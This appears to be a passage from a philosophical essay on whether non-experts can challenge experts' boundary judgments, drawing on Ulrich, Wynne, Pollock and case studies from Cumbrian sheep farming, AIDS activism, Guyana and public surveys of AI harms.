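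Harry Collins and Robert Evans set out to protect expertise, yet they give the premise some support. They worry that once lay people may contribute to technical decisions, it is hard to say where their participation should stop, which they call the problem of extension. They therefore divide such decisions into a technical phase, where people earn a say through specialist experience, with or without a degree, and a political phase, where people have a say because they have something at stake. Someone else, such as a solicitor, can represent a person's stake but cannot exercise her skill for her.

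Collins and Evans show that having a stake in a decision is different from having relevant skill, using the example of the Cumbrian sheep farmers whose knowledge government scientists neglected after the Chernobyl disaster. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired much of the farmers' stake in the decision but none of their knowledge of sheep.

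By the same reasoning, a hydrologist who says the losses downstream are acceptable is speaking as a citizen. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) puts moral understanding in the same class as speaking one's native language, as an expertise that people throughout a society share and mostly acquire early in life. If this is right, specialist training adds no comparable moral understanding.

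### Who chose the question?

Brian Wynne, who had done the research on the sheep farmers, objected to the whole scheme in *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003) and restated his position in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"* (2008). He agrees that scientists know more than other people about technical questions within their training. But he argues that Collins and Evans take the question itself for granted when they ask who knows enough to say what the risks are, because the public may be arguing about whether risk is the right thing to ask about.

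Someone who hears that a new technology's risk is small may understand the science and still object because she worries about becoming dependent on the people who run it. Once officials have called the technology a "risk issue", though, she seems not to have understood. Wynne adds that priorities affect which knowledge counts as good. People who care most about long-term sustainability might prefer a broad study of the environment to one that is precise only because it leaves so much out.

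Collins and Evans concede part of this. They write that where the science is still unsettled, experts "may not have been given questions that correspond with public concerns". They also allow that separating expertise from politics in a dispute over, say, a new quarry may be impossible in practice, though they think it is easy on paper.

Wynne is right that somebody chooses what to study before the technical work begins, and this matters for Ulrich. If the engineers begin by asking whether the dam wall will survive a flood, somebody has already decided to study the wall. A political phase that starts after the engineers have finished comes too late to change that decision, and their results will look purely technical.

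But Ulrich can't fully agree with Wynne, who holds that the scientific and policy sides of an issue are never clearly separate and that each helps to shape the other. If nobody could tell them apart at all, a lay person could never say that an expert's training was irrelevant to a particular choice. Ulrich needs the distinction that Collins and Evans draw, but he has to apply it to each question separately, including the questions that experts ask at the beginning.

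Fischer offers one way of sorting such questions. He distinguishes four levels at which people judge a policy:

- Does it meet the standard that somebody has set for it?
- Is that the right standard for this situation?
- Does the policy contribute to society as a whole?
- Is it part of the kind of society we want?

He argues that risk assessment stops at the first level and that citizens whom experts call irrational are often answering the other three. This criticism of risk assessment is fair, but one of his examples of a second-level objection is that a proposed nuclear power station would stand on a geological fault. Finding the fault takes a geologist, so citizens who move beyond the first level still face technical questions.

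Lay people's claims need sorting in the same way. In *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens' Insights and Non-Knowledge*, Krick (2025) examines what people learn from experience, such as what patients know about living with an illness or shopkeepers about their neighbourhood. She argues that this knowledge can be real expertise if it meets the same standards as any other expertise. It must bear on the problem, go beyond common knowledge, and come from competent, impartial people. She warns against treating preferences and opinions as knowledge.

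Impartiality is the difficult requirement, because the subject affects these people personally. Krick finds it particularly hard to separate their insights from their interests. She doesn't expect individuals to be detached, and suggests balancing the accounts of many people or consulting organisations that pool their members' experience. Collins and Evans notice a related problem in planning disputes, where residents know exactly how a quarry would harm their surroundings but may know nothing about how it would benefit the rest of the county.

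Applied to Ulrich's argument, Krick's standards imply that moral understanding isn't expertise if nearly everyone has it. The hydrologist has no special authority over whether the loss of a harvest is acceptable, but the farmer isn't an expert on this either, even though the harvest is hers. She can speak with authority about what has happened to her fields, but when she says the loss would be unacceptable, she is making a value judgment that other people may weigh against their own.

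### Does it matter, and can it occur?

Ulrich's argument can withstand these objections if one separates two questions that many boundary judgments mix: whether an effect the plan leaves out can occur, and whether it matters. Experts usually know more about the first, which is a question of fact, but they and lay people are equals on the second, which is a question of value.

Suppose that the engineer's report on his dam covers electricity, irrigation and flooding, and doesn't mention silt. Rivers carry silt, and when the water slows down in a reservoir much of it sinks to the bottom. Farmers further downstream, whose fields depend on a fresh layer after each flood, may then get clearer water and poorer soil. The report might leave this out for any of these reasons:

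| Why the report leaves out silt | Kind of question | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer forgot about it. | Fact | Another engineer, or a farmer who has seen what floods leave behind |
| He calculated that gates near the bottom of the dam will flush it through. | Fact | Somebody who can check the calculation |
| The farmers live in the next province, and his client asked only about this one. | Value | Anyone |
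| The soil will take sixty years to decline, and his report covers thirty. | Both | A specialist on the sixty years, anyone on the thirty |
| He expects harvests to fall by 2 per cent and considers this insignificant. | Both | A specialist on the 2 per cent, anyone on "insignificant" |

Ulrich's definition is so wide that he would call all of these boundary judgments. This makes some practical sense, because the farmer sees only a report that doesn't mention silt, and she can't tell which reason applies until she asks the engineer. His answer determines whether she can keep arguing as his equal.

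If his answer mixes fact and value, she may have to separate them. When he says that the fall in harvests will be insignificant, he is estimating its size and also judging that it doesn't matter much. She may have to accept his estimate of 2 per cent, at least until another specialist has checked it. But whether the loss matters depends on who bears it. A farm that sells most of its crop might hardly notice, while a family that eats everything it grows would lose about a week's food every year. The number of such families is another factual question, but nobody had a reason to ask it until someone challenged the word "insignificant".

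The farmer can also separate the two questions by saying, "If less silt reached us, it would matter to me." The engineer can show that the silt will get through, in which case her concern is reasonable but doesn't apply to this dam. But if he accepts that the dam will stop the silt, his authority as an engineer doesn't entitle him to tell her that the loss doesn't matter.

If nobody has studied the silt, neither of them knows whether the effect will occur, and they will probably disagree about who has the burden of proof. They may also disagree about how much evidence would justify ignoring the effect, which again requires comparing a lost harvest with a delayed dam.

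The farmer can ask about silt only if she thinks of it, and she probably will, because she has spent years watching brown water cover her fields. She is much less likely to ask about mercury, which can build up in fish after a new reservoir floods the land. She would care a great deal about poisoned fish and is able to judge how much they matter, but someone who knows about reservoirs has to tell her about the risk.

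## Whether showing an alternative is enough to defeat a claim

Suppose the farmer does ask about the silt, and the engineer admits that he left her fields out because his client asked only about one province. She has found a choice that his training can't justify. It doesn't follow that his conclusion is wrong, or even that he has to withdraw it. To get from equality about boundary judgments to a successful objection, Ulrich needs two more premises:

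4. A claim made without limits fails once somebody shows that it depends on an undeclared boundary judgment to which there is a reasonable alternative.
5. Showing this takes no expertise.

The word "reasonable" is an addition to Ulrich's 2005 account, in which he asks only that everyone can see "there may be options" for selecting the relevant facts and values.

### Undercutting and rebutting objections

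The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat an inference. Suppose a woman sees that a wall looks red and concludes that it is red. If the decorator tells her he painted it white, she has a reason to believe that it isn't red. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater. If she learns instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, the way it looks no longer supports her conclusion, because a white wall would look red under that lamp too. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. It gives her no reason to think the wall is some other colour, and it may well be red.

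Most boundary challenges undercut a claim, as a case from Lambeth, the borough that includes West Dulwich, helps show. The systems researchers Robert Flood and Michael Jackson (1991) applied Ulrich's questions to a police strategy on the carrying of knives and other weapons, in an article also titled *Critical Systems Heuristics*. The police had traditionally measured success by crime statistics, which leave out many crimes that people don't report, for example because they fear reprisals.

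Suppose the police announce that knife crime has fallen by a tenth and the streets are safer. A resident asks whether they have counted the victims who were too frightened to come forward. She hasn't shown that knife crime rose, but more fear could have reduced the number of reports, just as better policing could have. Even if the police counted every report correctly, the count doesn't show that the streets are safer until somebody finds out whether victims still report as often as they did.

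### A dam that leaves out the villages downstream

In an invented example, an engineer estimates that a dam will bring 100 million in benefits and cost 60 million, and concludes it will leave the country better off. He has not counted the households downstream, who fish in the river. A villager asks whether anyone counted them.

If their loss is *L* million, the net result is

100 − 60 − *L* = 40 − *L*.

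With a loss of 10 million, the dam still brings a net gain of 30 million. With a loss of 50 million, it leaves the country 10 million worse off. The villager doesn't know which figure is closer, and her question has a different effect on each of these statements:

- **"Among the people I counted, benefits exceed costs by 40 million."** This remains as true as it was before.
- **"The dam will leave the country better off."** This has lost its support, though it may turn out to be true.
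- **"The government should build the dam."** This has lost one argument in its favour and may have others.

So the villager has defeated the unlimited claim, in the sense that nobody is entitled to make it for now. To rebut it, she would have to show that the loss exceeds 40 million. If there are 2,000 households downstream, the loss would have to average more than 20,000 per household. She can probably say what the fish are worth to her own family, but somebody would have to survey the other households.

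Her question is valuable even before anyone answers it. Suppose the government considers losses of 10 million and 50 million equally likely. If it builds the dam without finding out which is right, it gains 30 million or loses 10 million, an average gain of 10 million. If it finds out first and builds only when the loss is 10 million, it gains 30 million or nothing, an average gain of 15 million. A reliable survey would therefore be worth up to 5 million to a government that cares only about the total.

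### How good the alternative has to be

Someone who merely remarks that there might be a red lamp somewhere hasn't undercut anything. If that were enough, nobody could ever trust their eyes. Ulrich's "there may be options" therefore sets the standard too low, at least for factual matters. The villager needs some reason to think the loss can occur, and she has one, since her neighbours live on fish that the dam would block. Whether the loss matters is a question of value, and for that she needs only a standard she could defend to other people.

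Flood and Jackson ask too much of planners. They write that a rival boundary shifts the burden of proof to the planners and leaves them "floundering to prove the superiority" of their own. But on Ulrich's account nobody can prove that a boundary is right, so every plan would fail this test. It is fairer to ask the engineer to give a reason for his boundary or limit his claim.

They add that experts who go on justifying a recommendation by their expertise disqualify themselves. This isn't always true, because expertise can help establish whether a loss will occur. The engineer might reply that the fish spawn in two tributaries that join the river below the dam, so the catch will hardly change. That would be a good answer, even though it relies on his expertise.

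### Whether the objector needs expertise

The villager needs to know that people live downstream, that they use the river, and that the engineer didn't count them. She can learn the last of these by asking him. The fifth premise therefore holds for her question, but it is less secure when the reason for expecting harm is technical, as with mercury in a new reservoir.

A lay person can often undercut a claim about a treatment or a dam without an expert's help, but she will usually need that help to rebut it. Lynch (2022), in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?*, mentions patients with thyroid and adrenal disease who challenged the standard treatments based on changes they had made to their own. He argues that they could make only limited progress without scientists willing to turn their ideas into hypotheses and test them.

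### If every claim has boundaries, does every claim fail?

Ulrich holds that all claims are selective. If selectivity were enough to defeat a claim, his argument would defeat every claim, including those in his own books. Unless he accepts that result, it is unclear why selectivity should defeat the engineer's conclusion.

Ulrich replies in his 2001 article that everybody relies on boundary judgments, so what matters is how people handle them. In the 2022 discussion he repeats his earlier point that planners can't avoid gaps in their justification, so others should judge them by how openly and self-critically they deal with those gaps. On this view the engineer is at fault for saying "the country" when he had counted only part of it. His claim would have held if he had said "the people I counted".

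This saves limited claims, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Nobody can declare every limit, so a determined objector can always find another undeclared boundary judgment. If the engineer adds the villages, for example, he still hasn't said how he valued a fish or how many years of fishing he included.

Ulrich comes close to supplying the missing rule about which omissions matter. He takes from Peirce the question of what difference a claim makes in practice, and the same question can be asked about an omission. The answer depends on what the expert claimed. If the engineer left out something that could change the total by at most 1 million, his conclusion still holds, because he has a margin of 40 million. But if he had claimed that nobody would lose, a single ruined fisherman would prove him wrong.

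How serious an undeclared boundary judgment is also depends on what the audience already understands. Ulrich and Reynolds observe that a good map makes its scale and symbols explicit. A road map leaves out most footpaths, which doesn't mislead drivers but becomes a problem when somebody uses the map to tell a walker there is no way over the hill. Similarly, an undeclared boundary judgment is a serious defect when listeners would draw a different conclusion if they knew about it.

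Ulrich seems to accept something like this in practice. In 2001 he described a project at Javeriana University in Bogotá, where facilitators used his questions to help plan information systems for teaching and research. They kept asking participants who or what else to include. To keep the process manageable, the organisers had fixed some limits in advance, including the budget and what the university could feasibly do. Ulrich noted that they acknowledged these limits, and he remarked that "bigger is not automatically better". He thought the project came close in many respects to what he intended.

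### The challenger's own boundaries

The engineer has the same right to ask the villager why she left out the town that is waiting for electricity. Why should such a question damage only his claim?

Ulrich answers that boundary critique "has only critical validity", and that people should always put forward boundary judgments with a question mark. The villager hasn't claimed that her boundary is the right one, so her challenge still stands if the engineer shows that it might not be. She can challenge his boundary without knowing which one is right.

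Flood and Jackson, for example, asked what would change if the police strategy had to serve the potential attacker as well as the people he might attack. Planners might then turn to unemployment, bad housing and divisions of class and race. A stabbing victim could reasonably ask who would protect her in the meantime, and Flood and Jackson need not deny this. They suggest repeating the exercise from the position of one group after another. This produces a "stack of tables", each containing criticisms of the plan from a different side, but it doesn't settle whom the police should serve.

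The reply works less well when the objector wants something, as most objectors do. A villager who asks "Did you count us?" commits herself to very little, but if she says "Don't build the dam", she is making a claim with practical consequences and has to defend the boundary judgments behind it. It then matters a great deal whether construction stops while the dispute is unsettled. If doubt is enough to stop the dam, she gets what she wants without having to justify it, and the town goes without electricity. If construction continues despite the doubt, the engineer can build the dam without having to justify it either.

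Ulrich would leave the choice between the two boundaries to democratic institutions, as "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity". This is sensible because somebody must decide and neither side can prove its case. But somebody must also decide who may take part, and Ulrich acknowledges that the choice of whom to consult is itself a boundary judgment in need of critique. If the villages lie across a border, their inhabitants may have no vote on the dam.

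People who draw different boundaries can sometimes include both sides' concerns instead of trading objections. Lynch discusses the Covid pandemic, when supporters of quarantine and supporters of reopening the economy each accused the other of ignoring something important. He suggests that planners should have included both health and the economy in their models and looked for policies that reduced the conflict between the two. The dam's planners could likewise count both the villages and the town. They would still leave something out, but the two groups could argue about the same figures.

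### Doubt in bad faith

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the American tobacco industry, with help from distinguished scientists, maintained the impression that researchers were still divided over whether smoking causes cancer. Some of the same scientists later cast doubt on global warming. The tobacco industry could try to undercut the evidence by calling for more research and pointing to other possible causes, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe.

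This worried Bruno Latour, who had spent years showing how much work and negotiation go into a scientific fact. In his 2004 essay *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, he discussed a Republican strategist who advised his party to stress the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour had also drawn attention to uncertainty in science, and he asked whether he had been wrong to help found a field that did so.

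Lynch, drawing on Oreskes, argues that such campaigns are less of a popular revolt than they appear. He attributes much of today's "post-truth" politics to scientists, mostly physicists, who dispute the consensus in fields outside their own and whose efforts suit companies that oppose regulation. If he is right, people who have hired many experts can also use an argument meant for people who have none.

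In the 2022 discussion, Ulrich has in mind powerful organisations that are defending claims, for example by announcing that they are "so far not aware of any damage". Boundary questions work well against that announcement, because one can ask who looked for damage, for how long, and among whom. But he doesn't discuss there what to do when such an organisation asks the questions itself. His advice to use a question mark is little help in that case, since the tobacco industry wanted to leave a question mark over the whole subject.

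The distinction between whether an effect occurs and whether it matters is more useful here. Proposing different values does not weaken the evidence that smoking causes cancer. But a tobacco company can ask why a minister who wants to ban smoking counts the years of life that smokers lose but not the pleasure they get or the incomes of tobacco farmers. This is a real boundary question, even though the company asks it to protect its profits. The minister can answer it, and her answer will not change how deadly cigarettes are.

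Ulrich's wide definition lacks this protection, because it would count every unanswered question about how tumours develop as a boundary judgment. Even a sound undercutting objection removes only the support it applies to. The engineer's conclusion depended on a single calculation, but the case against smoking draws on patient records, animal experiments and tissue studies, so most of the evidence remains if one study is flawed.

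Lynch wants critics to have research on neglected questions rather than rhetoric about them. That is good advice for the villager, who should want the survey. But funding research doesn't prove good faith. The tobacco industry funded a great deal of it, including work on causes of disease other than smoking.

### Admitting the boundary and carrying on

The engineer may also agree with everything the villager says, add a sentence to his report stating that he didn't count the villages, and tell the builders to start anyway. He would then meet Ulrich's demand that people declare the limits of their claims, but the villager would still lose her fish.

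Ulrich would again refer the dispute to democratic institutions, which he thinks "can work in a meaningful way" once people see how selective a claim is. Ulrich and Reynolds expect more of the engineer himself. They treat disclosure as one part of boundary critique. In the second part, which a footnote doesn't cover, people question whether a boundary is relevant, justified and ethically defensible, and trace what it could mean for everybody concerned.

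A small exchange in the 2022 discussion touches on the same problem. A reader called Gene asked Ulrich to sum up his approach in one sentence, and his answer ended with people limiting their claims accordingly. Gene said he might have ended it with people acting accordingly. Ulrich replied that he could "perfectly live with" that, although the two endings are very different for the villager.

Disclosure does achieve something, as one can see by writing out the reasoning of the minister who approves the dam:

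1. Among the people counted, the dam brings a net gain of 40 million.
2. The people not counted will lose less than 40 million, or their losses don't matter.
3. So the government should build the dam.

As long as the engineer claimed that the country would be better off, the minister could cite his report and skip the middle step. Once he limits his claim, she has to supply that step herself. She would need a survey to establish the size of the loss, and she would have to say publicly, as a politician, whether the loss matters. The engineer's admission therefore settles the dispute about his claim but not the dispute about the plan. It doesn't give the villager any power to make the minister answer.

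### Tests of a serious challenge

These replies all depend on telling a serious challenge from an idle or obstructive one. Ulrich's 2005 list of five tasks for boundary critique doesn't include a test for this, but one can be drawn from each task. The tests below are an interpretation, not his proposal. The table applies them to the villager and to an invented coal company. The company fears competition from the dam and asks whether the engineer has considered "all possible ecological effects".

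| Ulrich's task | Test of the challenge | The villager | The coal company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the boundary judgments behind a claim | Does the objector name a claim and something it leaves out? | Yes, the households downstream | No, it names no effect |
| Examine what difference they make | Would the alternative change who is harmed or what follows? | Yes, it adds people who may lose, and a large loss would reverse the result | Nobody can tell |
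| Find alternatives | Is there a reason to think the effect can occur, and could someone defend caring about it? | Yes, people live on the fish | It gives no reason |
| Seek mutual understanding | Would some answer satisfy the objector, and will she discuss her own boundary? | Yes, she wants a survey and agrees to count the town | No, it answers each study by asking for another |
| Challenge those who take their boundaries for granted or impose them | Has the expert failed to declare or explain the boundary? | Yes, he said "the country" | No, he has published a list of the ecological effects he studied |

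The second test, about who is harmed and what follows, is probably the most useful. Ulrich's 2001 distinction between the reference system planners work with and a claim's "context of application" suggests where to look for the answer. The context of application includes every effect the claim may impose on third parties, so the dam's includes the villages even though nobody put them in the calculation.

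Most of the tests concern the question rather than the person who asks it. If the coal company asked about the households downstream, the engineer should answer, because the households exist no matter who mentions them. The company might reveal its motives later if it got a good answer and kept asking the same question as though it hadn't.

The tests can also do harm if the engineer applies them himself, since he could dismiss a villager's sound objection for being badly put. She may say only "You've forgotten us," but he would then know whom he left out and could ask her for the rest.

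## What happens when non-experts try to question boundaries

Ulrich claims that most people can think of the right questions to ask about an expert's boundary judgments, even without special training. An invented example can't test this claim, because whoever writes it also chooses what the villager asks. Researchers could test it by watching people without special training question an expert and noting how the expert responds. Most of the relevant studies tested something easier, because either people answered questions that a researcher had prepared or the researcher did the questioning for them.

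### Learning the questions in Guyana

The ECOSENSUS project, for which Ulrich wrote his questions about the new crop, worked with the Makushi, an Amerindian people of the North Rupununi. *The ECOSENSUS Project* (Berardi, Bachler and colleagues, 2006) reports that a new road from northern Brazil to the Caribbean had put pressure on Makushi land, and that the authorities' reliance on written documents had long kept the Makushi out of decisions about that land. The team had £45,000 and 18 months to develop software for mapping the land and recording discussions about it. They built Ulrich's questions into the software.

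Ulrich and Reynolds, who both took part, first tried the questions on participants without giving them a purpose, and found that people interpreted the questions in very different ways. Participants understood the questions better once they had a reason to ask them, and found it easiest to describe their vision for the wetlands. The team also asked 18 participants to use the questions to voice concerns about plans for the area, and published some of the answers.

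Some of the answers are clear boundary judgments. One person observed that project managers and, to some extent, field researchers were making the decisions, and that nobody was collecting data on water quality because the testing kit had broken. Another wanted the North Rupununi District Development Board to decide, and someone else counted the local communities among the professionals. But one respondent thought the researchers ought to be the clients because they provide the information, and another answered a question about legitimacy by saying that using scientific data was the professional thing to do. These people were entitled to trust scientists, but their answers show that someone can work through Ulrich's questions without becoming more critical of experts.

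Few people answered the questions about legitimacy. Ulrich and Reynolds point out that English was a second language for most respondents, and that in Amerindian culture legitimacy rests with the village elders, so people do not readily raise the subject. Berardi and colleagues, writing during the project, report that some community members were also very wary of naming the power struggles they had been through, because of their history of "ethnic cleansing and disempowerment". The team decided to make its questions about power less direct.

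Someone who knows who has power over her may have good reason not to type it into a shared computer system, because doing so could put her at risk. This risk affects the very people for whom Ulrich designed the polemical use. Lack of ability was not the general problem. Within 20 minutes of seeing the software, community members were drawing their own maps of how people made decisions in the region. They also asked the team to change the symbol for a decision from a hammer to a handshake.

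Ulrich and Reynolds say they involved the Amerindian participants less than they had hoped. They attribute this partly to cultural differences, unfamiliar software and the shortness of the project. They also admit that the project team started from the tools promised to the sponsor instead of first finding out what the users needed. The participants answered a facilitator's questions, but nobody had to defend a plan to them. Ulrich and Reynolds suggest ways to word a challenge, but they don't describe any participant challenging a planner.

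### Researchers who ask for other people

In their 1991 article on police strategy in Lambeth, Flood and Jackson found "scant record" of anyone using Ulrich's method. They reworked an earlier study that one of the police force's chief superintendents had helped carry out. That study covered 12 groups and agencies, including the Home Office, shops that sold knives, magistrates, and people who carried weapons.

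Flood and Jackson answered all 12 of Ulrich's "is" questions themselves, as far as their knowledge allowed, and then answered one "ought" question in full, from the position of a person who carries a knife. Such people had been the hardest to consult in the original study, which had approached them through youth clubs, Afro-Caribbean clubs and youth custody centres. The education authority had refused to let the researchers hold discussions with children in schools. At two of the clubs, people said they feared attack and that carrying a knife gave them status. Flood and Jackson concluded that the police strategy gave people who carried weapons little chance to take their fate into their own hands, but their own study also gave these people little chance to do so, because the two academics answered on their behalf.

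They describe the polemical use of boundary judgments but chose to concentrate on the list of questions, so their article is evidence that trained researchers can use the list to find gaps in a plan. They were unsure what to do with the gaps they found. They ask why the people who make a plan should "bother to take account of" those it affects, a question they think Ulrich neglects.

Planners did have to listen to criticism in a study Reynolds carried out in Botswana in the 1990s. He evaluated three projects that were supposed to give rural people a say in planning, and spoke to 78 people connected with them. In one critique, he asked whether getting more poor people to attend planning exercises would reduce poverty, given evidence since the mid-1970s linking poverty to the fencing of communal land. A herder might well have asked the same question, but Reynolds was the one who asked it, and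 he had read the evidence. His interviewees came mostly from government departments, donor agencies, consultancies and charities. He relied on the departments and charities to represent the rural poor, an assumption he recorded in his notes. He received a good deal of feedback and discussed his findings at a seminar with more than 50 participants, but Ulrich and Reynolds do not mention any resulting changes to the projects.

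Ulrich's questions have also been applied to digital technology, again by academics. *Sidewalk and Toronto* (2019) uses them to examine plans for a "smart" district in Toronto and lists polemical questioning of experts as one of their uses.

### Whether the questions are too wordy

In the discussion under Ulrich's 2022 article, a reader called Michelle said she had studied the questions for a master's project at the Open University. The people she interviewed appreciated the purpose of the questions, but she found the wording "inaccessible to those who need to question experts". Ulrich replied that the questions were as long as they had to be, and that most people could manage with a short version once they had understood the point. He had taught students from many fields and working adults, and their speed and enthusiasm had encouraged him. He added that interviewing students was perhaps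 not the best way to discover the power of the questions, though Michelle had not said that her interviewees were students.

Neither of them gives figures, and both could be right. People may pick up the questions quickly when Ulrich, who invented them, is teaching the class, but struggle when they meet them on paper. The second situation is much closer to that of someone preparing for a public meeting. One of the 12 questions asks what secures "the emancipation of those affected from the premises and promises of those involved". A tenant who wanted to raise this with an engineer would do better to ask, "What if we don't want what you're offering?" Ulrich reviewed the profile in which Pohl advises people to prepare concrete questions like this, so he presumably doesn't object to rewording.

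Elsewhere, Ulrich makes the skill sound harder to acquire. He describes a generalist who specialises in boundary critique, says this requires "a good level of general education and an open mind", and suggests eight training routines. He is writing about people who evaluate plans professionally, and asking one good question at a meeting requires much less training. Even so, a skill that takes this much training will probably not be equally common among experts and lay people.

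### An expert who cooperates

The Swiss network that published Pohl's profile also made a training video of people trying out the method. In it, a researcher from the Swiss Seismological Service presents a plan to send earthquake information to people's phones through an app that warns of several natural hazards. The participants ask her Ulrich's questions in their own words.

| What a participant asked | What the expert answered | What her answer left open |
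|---|---|---|
| How would she measure success? | By how many people open or forward the message | Whether they act on it |
| Shouldn't she count the lives saved? | The calculation would need some difficult assumptions | Whether the app would save anyone |
| What about elderly people who don't have smartphones? | The app is for smartphone users, and an audio version would help people who can't read | How the warning reaches someone who has no phone |
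| What about animals such as dogs and cats? | A website gives advice about pets, such as keeping a carton ready for a budgie | What happens to farm animals |

This comes closest to what Ulrich had in mind, because participants questioned an actual expert about her own work and made progress. According to the network, she told them about limits related to data protection, liability and her assumptions, and the group began developing better ways to measure the app's effectiveness.

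However, she had agreed to be there and was willing to help. The meeting was also partly a role play in which everyone pretended she was presenting her plan at a federal office. The network calls the participants a "transdisciplinary crowd", which suggests they were used to working with researchers from other fields. One participant asked about elderly people without smartphones, but none of the participants belonged to that group.

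The expert's answer to that question also misses the point, because an audio message helps someone who can't read but not someone without a phone. The expert had said earlier that one person with a smartphone could pass the warning to everyone else in the room, but that doesn't help a widow who lives alone. Nobody follows this up in the edited video. An objector therefore has to ask a good first question and also notice when the expert has answered a different one. This takes concentration and some nerve, but no knowledge of earthquakes.

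### Farmers who knew their sheep

The best-known study of lay people facing less cooperative experts, which is unrelated to Ulrich's work, concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. In June the government banned farmers from moving or slaughtering sheep there, at first for three weeks. Its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly because clay soils bind caesium. But the hills had acid, peaty soils, from which plants kept absorbing the caesium, and the sheep kept eating it. The government lifted the last restrictions in Cumbria only in 2012.

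Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew things the scientists needed to know. The scientists spread a clay mineral on some plots to see whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep in to graze there. Farmers warned them that hill sheep lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists ignored the warning and later gave up the experiment for much the same reason. Official advisers also told farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass, but the farmers knew that this grass was scarce and that using it up would cause trouble later in the year.

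With these objections, the farmers were correcting a factual mistake, which required expert knowledge of sheep but no radiation physics. A retired teacher in the same village, equally worried about the caesium, couldn't have told the scientists what happens to hill sheep in a pen. The case therefore supports consulting the people a plan affects, but not the claim that objectors need no expertise.

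Another of their questions comes closer to Ulrich's idea. Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and they asked to see measurements from before 1986. This challenged a boundary in time, because officials had treated the contamination as though it began with Chernobyl. Anyone could have asked the question, though answering it took laboratory work. Wynne reports that scientists later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including weapons tests and the fire. The question was a good one, but the farmers didn't get a satisfactory answer at the time.

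### Patients who learned the science

American AIDS activists had more success in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). Many researchers wanted to test new drugs on patients who were as alike as possible and took no other medicines, so that the results would be easy to interpret. The activists objected that patients often took several medicines at once, and that a trial that excluded such patients might not show how well a drug would work for them.

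This is a boundary judgment about whom a trial should count, and a patient could have challenged it by asking, "Would you let someone like me in?" The activists also read journals, went to conferences and taught themselves virology, immunology and statistics. One New York activist compiled a glossary of the terms he had to learn. They found that some statisticians already favoured broader trials, and could now use their arguments. Activists eventually sat on the committees of the federal programme that ran the trials.

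Ulrich could correctly reply that they needed no virology to see that the trials left people out. But to get the rules changed, they also had to show that researchers could admit a wider range of patients and still learn whether a drug worked, which is a technical question.

It is hard to say how much the activists' learning contributed. They also held demonstrations and attracted press coverage, and the researchers needed people with AIDS to enrol in trials and take the pills as instructed. The farmers had no comparable leverage over the scientists. Experts might have ignored someone with neither technical knowledge nor leverage, however good her question was.

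According to Epstein, learning the science also increasingly divided the activists who had mastered it from those who had not. A patient who knew no immunology could now be at a disadvantage among activists as well as doctors.

### Harms of AI that the experts left out

Studies of AI have involved many more people. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited from several ethnic groups and two age groups. Participants read about "Tech-X", a fictional system much like the chatbots of the time, and about a version five to ten years more advanced. Each chose a task for the technology and described the harm it could do if it failed or somebody misused it. They also named the groups it would harm most, which is close to Ulrich's question about the affected.

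Mun and colleagues found that participants' answers complemented experts' lists of harms. For example, participants raised distrust of institutions and the need for regulation to protect mental health. The survey also asked what would happen if nobody developed the application. These answers were more closely related to participants' final verdicts than were their views about the effects of developing it. An assessment that considered only the effects of developing AI would have missed much of what mattered to these people. But the researchers, rather than the participants, had thought of including the other scenario.

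In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied what people write about AI harms without being asked by researchers. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about such harms. They sorted these into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, which covered the risks experts had already listed and added more specific ones, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation. They also found growing concern about AI agents that breach people's privacy or security, employers who adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

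Mun's participants imagined harms, whereas many of the Reddit users described things that had happened to them. Their grief over losing a companion is a good example of what outsiders can contribute. A company that withdraws a companion can count its users and the cost of serving them but still overlook how attached some of them have become. Users can report this attachment without knowing anything about how the model works.

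However, the figure of 575,000 is too high. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had picked out and rejected 15. At that rate, roughly 170,000 of the posts would not be about harms from AI, although Rowe and colleagues expected the later sorting to remove many of them. They also caution that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

The researchers, most of whom work at Google, had to draw boundaries of their own. They left out posts that contained only general complaints about account access or company policies. They counted a hypothetical harm only if the writer clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress, so they excluded calm predictions of the same harm. Such rules make a huge collection manageable, but they also mean that an AI developer's employees helped decide which complaints about AI counted.

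Both studies miss harms that people don't notice or can't put into words. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the public may lack the vocabulary and knowledge to report the failures they encounter. A woman who is turned down for a flat, for example, may not know that software ranked the applicants. A list of harms in plainer language wouldn't tell her this, but it helps people who lack the vocabulary. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes one such list, which Abercrombie and colleagues designed for a wider public in 2024 because they thought the existing lists suited researchers and policymakers better.

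Together, the two larger studies give good evidence for part of Ulrich's argument. Ordinary people can name harms and affected groups that specialists have missed, which gives them alternatives to the specialists' boundaries. But the participants didn't use these alternatives to challenge anyone. The researchers compared their answers with the experts' lists, and no participant had to show that a particular developer's claim depended on leaving something out. Finding a harm that is missing from a general list doesn't show this, because the harm may be irrelevant to the claim.

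### A challenge to an expert who resists

None of these studies shows what happens when people who have only a boundary question put it to an expert who doesn't want to answer. The Swiss participants had a willing expert, and the West Dulwich objectors had a barrister. The farmers and the activists met resistance, but the farmers knew about sheep and the activists had learned about medicine.

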